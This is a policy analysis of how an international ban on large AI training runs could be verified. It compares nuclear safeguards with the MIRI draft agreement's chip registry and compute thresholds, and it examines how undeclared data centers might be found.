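The reasoning is technical as well as political. A country that diverts used reactor fuel still needs a plant to extract the plutonium. If inspectors are confident that no such plant exists, they have less need to check the fuel every few months. In a 2002 booklet, the IAEA called the new combination "integrated safeguards" and described it as the best mix of old and new measures for the money available.

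To qualify for fewer inspections, a country needs the IAEA's "broader conclusion", a finding that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, with no sign of undeclared work. The agency reached this conclusion for nine countries for 2001. For 2024, it did so for 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of an IAEA release. It was still evaluating whether there was undeclared work in another 61. A country that signs the protocol can therefore face years of extra reporting before it receives the finding.

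The IAEA later developed this into the state-level concept. Inspectors use all the information they have to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole, and they plan their work around the ways the country might realistically obtain a bomb. The IAEA (2014) defended the approach, arguing that it let the agency concentrate on technical objectives and avoid unnecessary inspections.

Some governments distrusted the judgment this requires. Russia and others complained that the IAEA might treat countries unequally or rely on intelligence from their rivals. Governments had raised similar objections in 1997. Iran's delegate said the agency must not let the protocol become a political tool, and that whoever supplied information about a country should bear some responsibility for its accuracy. India doubted that the savings would cover the cost.

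A fixed inspection schedule wastes effort on countries nobody suspects, but every country can see that the others get the same treatment. Inspectors who use judgment can make fewer visits, but governments have to trust their reasons for each one. An AI treaty that offered lighter checks at data centers in return for a full account of a country's chips would face the same tradeoff.

### Did the checking outgrow the ban?

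The NPT had always forbidden countries like Iraq to build nuclear weapons, in secret as well as openly. The protocol brought verification closer to covering that whole ban. Its main provisions match specific failures in Iraq. They require reports on every building at a site, on makers of centrifuges and magnetic separators, and on domestic uranium production.

The Additional Protocol left the ban unchanged but extended observation well beyond prohibited activities. Governments now report graphite production and reactor plans to an international agency, although both are legal. The added observation was still quite narrow. It covered a list of specialized industries, and inspectors needed a specific question before they could enter a factory that held no nuclear material.

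India's delegate feared that a few cases of cheating would be used to justify making the whole system "unnecessarily intrusive". The protocol does let the board extend the lists of reportable activities and equipment on expert advice, and changes take effect four months later without each country having to ratify them. AI inspectors would probably need a similar power, because a fixed list of chips would soon be out of date, but that power would also let the treaty's reach expand with little public debate.

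Some supporters expected more intrusive inspections later. Canada's delegate said safeguards suited to a world with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons would not be good enough for one with far fewer. Blix agreed that inspectors would need to go further in a world almost free of nuclear weapons. One secret bomb matters more when nobody else has any. People who think a single forbidden AI model could be catastrophic would probably want stronger inspections than the protocol's from the start.

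### How far an AI chip resembles uranium

Nuclear material and AI chips are both physical goods that come from specialized industries, that most owners use lawfully, and that a violator needs in large quantities. The protocol covers companies that make enrichment equipment. An AI agreement could similarly cover the few companies that can make advanced chips, so that inspectors could learn about new supplies before they reach a data center.

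Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium. Uranium is a bulk material that changes form and sticks to pipes, so even an honest operator's records never exactly match the measured amount. A chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. If a data center should have 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, measurement error can't explain the difference.

However, inspectors learn less about what an owner is doing from counting chips than from accounting for nuclear material. They can measure how enriched uranium is and judge how far it is from use in a weapon. The fuel in Iran's Bushehr reactor, for example, is enriched to 4.5 percent and would need much more enrichment before it could go into a bomb. A chip is physically the same before, during and after a forbidden training run, so verifying the run requires records or measurements of the computing itself. These are more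 likely than a uranium sample to reveal customers' private business.

Environmental sampling has no close equivalent for AI training either. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find long after the work has stopped. Training draws power and produces heat while it runs, but it leaves no residue to collect afterward. Inspectors who arrive after training ends would depend on logs, witnesses and whatever else the chips or the operator had recorded.

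An AI developer can also rent chips in another country over the internet, whereas a uranium enrichment plant must have the uranium on site. A government might truthfully report every chip on its territory and still not know what its companies are training abroad. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide whether the host country, the chip owner or the customer should report the work.

Experts dispute how much plutonium a bomb takes, but the physics stays the same. An AI treaty would have to keep lowering its thresholds as training methods improved.

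Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can lock it up again, but a trained model is a file that somebody may have copied before inspectors find the chips that produced it. Detecting a forbidden training run late is therefore less useful than detecting a diversion of nuclear material late, so an AI inspectorate would have stronger reasons to watch computing as it happens.

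## From a training limit to a chip registry: the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025, a complete treaty of fifteen articles by Scher and colleagues, describes an inspectorate that would do this. The United States and China would lead, other countries would join, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it restricts research as well as training. But its training limit could stand alone as a narrow ban, and the articles around it show how much checking Scher and colleagues think such a limit needs.

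### What the draft bans and what it monitors

The draft forbids any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute used for strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10²⁴ FLOP. They left this margin because better algorithms would make later models trained with the same compute more capable. People could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed the limit by mid-2025. They could not improve those models much, because a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training (further training of a finished model). The agency could allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

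Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed with permission. The developer would hand over the training code, estimate the FLOP and give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The agency could pause the run and ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. Smaller runs would need no report.

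Under the draft, inspectors would therefore look most closely at lawful work. To check the 10²⁴ limit, an inspector needs to know how much computation a run used, but very little about its code. Inspectors would need to see the code of medium-sized runs because those runs are allowed to use only methods on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Scher and colleagues also want the agency to see how capable models of this size are becoming, so that it can adjust the limits.

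Inspectors could not take data away from the site. But the agency would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so a company in a third country would disclose details of its training runs to the two countries with the strongest AI industries. The IAEA, by contrast, may not share its findings with other governments, with narrow exceptions.

### How a limit on FLOP becomes a register of chips

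Inspectors can search a building for chips but not for FLOP, so the draft requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that they can monitor. Most of the remaining articles help enforce this rule or restrict research.

| Provision | What it requires | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP and no post-training above 10²³ | The ban itself |
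| Approval of medium-sized runs | Inspectors see the code, data and model | Mainly checking the research rules |
| Consolidation | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities | Verification |
| Chip register | Location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in those clusters | Verification |
| Production tracking | Inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility | Verification |
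| Chip-use checks | Continuous monitoring at declared facilities | Verification |
| Research restrictions | Limits on work toward better general-purpose training, training across many sites, and better AI chips | A further ban, which also protects verification |
| Interviews, job tracking and resident auditors | Researchers explain what they are working on | Verification of the research rules |
| Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Access to suspected sites within 24 hours of an approved request | Verification of both bans |

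Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the agency a register. The country would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the agency certified its destruction. Owners would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were. Smaller clusters might have to move into a shared facility, and their owners would then use them over the internet. According to MIRI, a well-funded university lab has about 16 H100s, so a lab with slightly more could lose physical possession of its machines.

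The rule applies to any cluster above a set speed, whatever its purpose, so it covers every supercomputer. Scher and colleagues accept that some military and intelligence data centers would exceed the limit while doing nothing related to AI. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at these sites, but it does not exempt them. That is stricter than the American version of the Additional Protocol, which lets the government exclude sites on national security grounds.

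Tracking chip production would directly involve few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case a buyer was assembling a cluster from loose chips. They would need the agency's approval to export modern processors of any kind to countries outside the agreement. A narrow ban could drop the export rule for ordinary processors, which is aimed at non-members. It would be harder to drop the monitoring of small sales, because a buyer could then build a cluster without registering it.

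If governments adopted only the training limit, they could drop the research restrictions, the interviews and the list of approved methods. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, governments would still need the register, production tracking and monitoring of declared sites.

### The arithmetic behind 16 chips

The 16-chip rule is meant to make a forbidden run on unregistered hardware impractically slow. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Scher and colleagues assume that a developer trains in FP8 and achieves 50 percent of the top speed, or about 990 trillion operations a second per chip. Sixteen chips then do about 1.58×10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they take 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP.

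| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The draft includes continuous monitoring at declared sites because someone could use a large data center to break the ban in an afternoon, between inspections (see the last row).

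The rule does much less to enforce the lower threshold. A lab with 16 H100s would not have to register them, but it would need American and Chinese approval for any run longer than about a week. If it trained without approval, the register would not show the run. Scher and colleagues accept that people could train models with more than 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips, and consider training at that scale harmless for now.

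The two-year figure also assumes that a violator has only one such group of chips. With 24 groups working together, the run would take a month. The draft forbids owners to network small stockpiles or move them between sites to avoid monitoring. It also restricts research into distributed training, which splits one run among distant machines. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests other defenses, such as a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters. Checking could also extend beyond chips to communications, with internet providers looking for suspicious data transfers, though a competent violator might disguise them.

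Timing is another weakness. The treaty text allows 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents is expected to continue into the second year. A hidden cluster of 99 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden training run in about four months.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, partly because few private individuals would own that many. A lower limit would give a larger margin but would cover more owners and smaller, harder-to-find clusters. They say the limit might still have to drop to eight.

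### How fast the limits would have to fall

As training methods improve, reaching a given capability takes less computation, and the smallest cluster worth watching shrinks at the same rate. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the required computation halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

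Newer estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. That estimate includes gains from better training data and post-training as well as better algorithms.

A month after publishing the draft, MIRI released a much higher figure of its own. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computation that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of ability. That minimum fell sixteenfold a year on the median trend and sixtyfold on a weighted average. The paper's estimate for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

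The difference matters a lot for a rule about 16 chips. The table below shows how soon smaller hardware could do what 16 H100s do today. The last column uses MIRI's estimate that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | One H100 matches today's 16 after | A consumer PC matches them after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
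| 10 times | 1.2 years | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| 20 times | 11 months | 1.3 to 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 8 months | 11 to 15 months |

These periods consider only speed. Consumer machines also have much less memory, which could keep large models off them for longer.

The measured rates may not apply under a ban, because they come from years when training runs were growing quickly. Some improvements save more computation in larger runs. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Compared with an older design, it cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. As developers scaled up, they gained more from the same invention, and the added gains looked like the result of new ones.

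*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply only a 2.2-fold improvement a year. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit, so the estimates for larger training runs are extrapolated.

If this explanation is right, a ban on larger runs would also slow the improvement in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model in which abilities stop improving once training computation stops growing. It also warns that researchers who could not use larger runs might learn to do more with small ones, as university labs already do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure directly how much better models become at a fixed size, which is what matters under a ban. Its estimates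 of the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 on its scale of ability.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, may also inflate the faster figures. It can take very little computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. A violator could copy existing models this way, but not a dangerous ability that no model yet had. However, Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

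Threefold a year is thus a defensible guess for a world with a ban, but a treaty could not safely depend on it. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. According to the 2024 study, the transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the assumed rate. For such emergencies, the draft lets the agency's head lower the FLOP limits or the cluster limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

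### Restricting research to avoid watching home computers

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research so that the limits never fall far enough to cover consumer computers. They write that monitoring such computers is "certainly not morally desirable".

The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, distributed training, and more efficient AI chips. It includes chip design partly because a data center with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Work on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted unless it also advanced general abilities. The agency would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. People could not fund, teach or publish the banned work.

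American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked in related fields. They could also track those people's jobs and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Extending the monitoring to the chip industry could involve companies with around a million employees. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

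This would replace one intrusion with another, though it would affect far fewer people than monitoring home computers, at least if the officials concentrated on leading researchers. Those researchers would face questions about their ideas and careers, and the law would limit what they could say, whereas people whose computers were monitored could still publish anything.

The speech limits have some precedent. American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in private work. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that secrecy rule was constitutional.

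The research rules would also make inspections of computing more intrusive, since they are the main reason inspectors would read the code of lawful training runs. This weakens the case for the rules for anyone who wants only a narrow ban. Scher and colleagues would still want them, because they want to stop dangerous AI however it is developed. They accept that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they think uncontrolled AI development carries greater authoritarian risks.

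The exchange also works only if the rules stop the research. A large secret program would need many specialists, and Barnett thinks governments might notice if leading researchers disappeared into one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would help much less, and governments would again have to choose between monitoring smaller computers and letting the ban fail.

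A government could avoid both intrusions by treating the ban as temporary, lowering the limits for as long as the checks remained tolerable and then letting the agreement expire. Barnett argues that restraint for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. By the slower estimates of progress, a training ban alone might last a few years. That would not satisfy MIRI, which wants a halt that could last decades, but it might be enough for governments that mainly want time to prepare.

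The freedom to run existing models is conditional too. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so if somebody trained a dangerous one, Barnett says, governments would have to monitor inference, including on small clusters. The same applies to a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously need such controls, but they were writing about models from August 2025.

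### How other proposals set the limits

Other proposals start with much higher limits. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author who works for the campaign group PauseAI, discusses an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP.

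Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate these limits, some of which cap the speed of a cluster rather than the total computation in a training run. Dividing the speeds by 990 trillion operations a second converts them into H100-equivalents as the MIRI draft defines them. If the speeds in the other proposals are for 8-bit operations, the converted figures would be half as large.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
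|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,100 H100-equivalents | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 101,000 | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,010 |

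Aguirre's limit on computing speed applies to inference, so his proposal restricts running AI as well as training it. Under his rule against distillation, a small model's total includes the computation that went into any larger model that supplied its training data. Checking that total would require records of where the data came from, which the chip registry would not contain.

A higher training limit can make the checking much narrower. Suppose inspectors want the same margin as the MIRI draft, so that any unregistered cluster would need at least two years to finish a forbidden run. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they must register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The threshold rises to 160 for a limit of 10²⁵, 1,600 for 10²⁶ and 16,000 for 10²⁷.

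If the threshold were 16,000 H100-equivalents, the register would contain only very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s. Satellites can usually identify AI data centers of that size if nobody is hiding them. About 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power of 100 H100s. The MIRI limit is lower still, and a cluster of that size could be in an ordinary office or laboratory.

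*A Narrow Path* would require a license to operate a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents, even though the cluster would need more than 300 years to reach the proposal's higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The low speed limit makes more sense for enforcing the license that the proposal requires above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster could reach in about three years. Governments that wanted to enforce only the ban could leave thousands of smaller operators alone.

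However, they would allow much more capable models, and the advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models regularly and lowering the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. If the requirement fell threefold a year, a limit that started at 10²⁷ would reach MIRI's 10²⁴ in a little over six years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take three years. Inspectors who had started with clusters of 16,000 H100-equivalents would then have to track clusters of 16.

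## Finding data centers that nobody declared

Inspectors can only track a small cluster if they know it exists. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small an undeclared site can be and still be found with the available methods. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips would be the first task to fail as the compute threshold was lowered.

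### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Lowering the threshold gives inspectors more declared sites to monitor, which costs more. But each site is no harder to monitor, and inspectors can have a site's power cut off if other methods fail.

Tracking new chips is also manageable, because a few companies control essential steps in production. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. In the worst case, governments could stop production. Smaller secret factories might become possible later, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain easier to find than the data centers that use their chips.

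Smaller hidden clusters are harder to find because they look more like ordinary businesses and more buildings could hold them. However, a thorough search might be needed only once if governments tracked all new chips, because none could then reach a hidden site after the agreement began. Lowering the threshold later would still require a new search for smaller clusters.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance, five include electricity monitoring and five include whistleblower protections. Only two, both from MIRI, would track where AI researchers work. *Keep the Future Human* and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues list no methods for finding hidden sites.

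### Following the chips from their sellers

Sales records are a natural place to start. Public estimates match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers, whom the estimates treat as one group, and 3.36 million belong to other owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists who these others are likely to be: smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and research laboratories. (Epoch AI, which made the estimates, counts in H100-equivalents, so the "chips" here are probably H100-equivalents too.)

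Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining chips. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the true limit could be higher. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. A company with a million chips could keep 10,000 of them in an undeclared building without changing the ownership figures.

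Chips can also change hands after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Many of these chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centers, so this is not an estimate of secret computing. But it suggests that sales records can be wrong about hundreds of thousands of chips, even under American export controls.

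The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers, and the governments would find the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the proposal for a podcast, write that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

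Even the missing 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents could matter a great deal. An operator who controlled all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under six weeks. Because *Plan A* would let lawful AI projects keep advancing under supervision, it tolerates this risk. It calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. However, its list of topics for further research notes that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains quite uncertain.

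### What satellites can find

Investigators who know that a company has chips still have to find the building that houses them. Large AI data centers stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. At 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. That much computing equipment fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and such cooling is unusual in a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

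Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed the only four below that size, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. None of the sites fell between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might work somewhat below 10.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure relies on this single analysis. They say it shows that sites of that size can be detected, but does not establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. Inspectors would also need to know how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers, since each false alarm could mean a visit to an innocent business.

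Epoch AI's public map of data centers shows how such a search works in practice. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They often start with a lead from another source. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. They then searched images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

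Amazon's standard buildings are also an exception to the rule about cooling. They have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as data centers pack more power into the same space.

By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten had reported 15 percent in July. Official inspectors could probably find more, because they could demand records and, unlike Epoch AI, would not have to concentrate on new sites. But Epoch AI has mostly looked for much larger sites than those inspectors would worry about. The largest on its list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 150 times as many as a 10-megawatt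 site.

These results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors therefore could not completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also say the effect of concealment needs much more study.

### Small sites resemble ordinary businesses

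Below 10 megawatts, a data center's cooling and power use become much more ordinary. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten describe three sizes of site.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Usual cooling | American commercial buildings with similar equipment | Others with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 percent of those up to 18,500 square meters | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses |
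| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | 3 percent | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent | Mid-size businesses that operate day and night |

For a data center of 1,000 H100-equivalents, satellite images could still rule out most buildings, because few have central chillers. But some hospitals and hotels do have them, and a chiller there wouldn't look suspicious. A data center of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container.

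Electricity records present the same difficulty. A data center uses power steadily day and night, while most businesses use less when closed. But telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The average mine therefore uses as much power as a data center with 75,000 H100-equivalents.

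Koopmanschap and Barten say a steady load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among millions of businesses in the United States. That estimate may be too high, because their source is a federal table that counts buildings by size, not power use. Parshall counted only about 235,000 American sites that use at least 130 kilowatts.

Even on Parshall's figure, 3,000 random inspections among the 235,000 sites would have only about a 1 in 80 chance of finding a single small hidden cluster. Random inspections worked in Parshall's example because there were about 131 groups to find. To find just one, inspectors would need other information to decide which sites to visit.

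### How much computing a missed site could do

The consequences of missing a site depend heavily on where the ban sets its limit. The next table extends the MIRI draft's calculation to higher limits.

| H100-equivalents at the hidden site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
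| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

If satellites can find any site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site just below that size could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, but would need about three years to break one of 10²⁷. This level of detection would give governments at least two years to find a site before it could finish a forbidden run, for any limit above about 6×10²⁶ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁷ could therefore rely mainly on satellites and sales records, provided that nobody hid a much larger site.

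This advantage might not last long. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year and governments lowered the limit to match, a limit of 10²⁷ would drop below 6×10²⁶ in about five months. Governments that accepted one year's warning instead of two could rely on satellites for a little over a year.

A larger site could also train a more capable secret model. In a year, the site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, or 60 percent of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A cluster of 100 could do only about 3×10²⁴, roughly the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, so inspectors might be able to ignore it until training methods improved.

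### What the search reveals about other people

Satellite images mostly show the outsides of buildings, and anyone can already buy them. They can still reveal business information. Epoch AI can estimate a data center's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling fans, and then use that to estimate its computing power. Its estimates of power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but a country can refuse to let them into its airspace.

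Sales records show what lawful customers have bought, and perhaps what they plan to do next. Investigators looking for clusters of 10,000 chips could focus on large buyers and resellers. To find clusters of 16 chips, they would also need purchase records from university laboratories and small companies.

Electricity records cover practically everyone, and detailed readings can show when a business opens, closes or cuts back its work. Utilities could limit what inspectors learn by searching the records themselves and reporting only customers with a steady load above a set cutoff. A cutoff of 10 megawatts would mostly identify large industrial sites, while one of 100 kilowatts would also include many supermarkets and warehouses. Sacramento's cutoff for suspected cannabis growers was only about three times the average household's use.

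Electricity searches are also less reliable between rival countries because they require help from utilities, and a government hiding a data center could tell its utilities not to cooperate or to falsify the records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Monitoring internet traffic would expose many people's communications while revealing little about hidden training. The distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the data center, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest, intermittent traffic to leave it. Sensors that detect vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions affect far fewer people, because someone has to place them near a building already under suspicion. They can help confirm that a site is a data center but can't be used to search a whole country.

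Other methods rely on people who might know about the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as more robust than satellite images, which it treats as a supplement. The paper is based on published research and interviews with 18 experts.

Whistleblower programs probably intrude least on uninvolved people, since employees come forward only if they think they have seen a violation. False accusations are still possible, and reports could expose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, confidential reporting. The programs are fairly simple to set up, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden site and how loyal those people are to its operator.

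Interviews involve many more people, most of whom would have nothing to report. Better lie detectors might make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can search a country without its permission, but other countries may struggle to check the agencies' evidence.

Informants also become less useful as clusters shrink, because fewer people need to know about them. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They say that checking smaller operations could mean intruding on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware. They suggest that leaving small operations alone could be an advantage, because it limits government overreach. To find small operations, a government would have to question more people, each less likely to know anything.

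*Introducing Plan A* warns that an agreement between governments that distrust each other would become unworkable if university-scale hardware could train a dangerous model. It adds that preventing this entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

### MIRI's answer to the worry about secret projects

Scher and colleagues want a limit low enough that satellites could miss many sites capable of exceeding it. They would have intelligence agencies and police in the member countries combine satellite images, electricity data, supply records, whistleblower reports and inspections, since one method might find a site that another missed. They also want to start soon, because they think large secret government data centers probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them once they recognize AI's strategic importance.

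MIRI does not expect to find every chip. One member of its governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though the number should fall as chips wear out. That is a small share of the world's total but a lot of computing power. A single operator with 500,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 23 days.

For this reason, the draft also relies on monitoring researchers and on the threat of punishment. A government caught running a secret project could face sanctions, and other countries could eventually act to disrupt the project. These measures could discourage cheating even with an imperfect search, but only if governments thought they had a serious chance of being caught.

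Scher and colleagues admit they cannot predict how well this would work. They say leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control by several countries to limit abuse of the new monitoring. Those safeguards would be easier to apply to treaty inspectors than to intelligence agencies, which work in secret and would do much of the searching for small sites.

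## Checking a declared data center without reading its work

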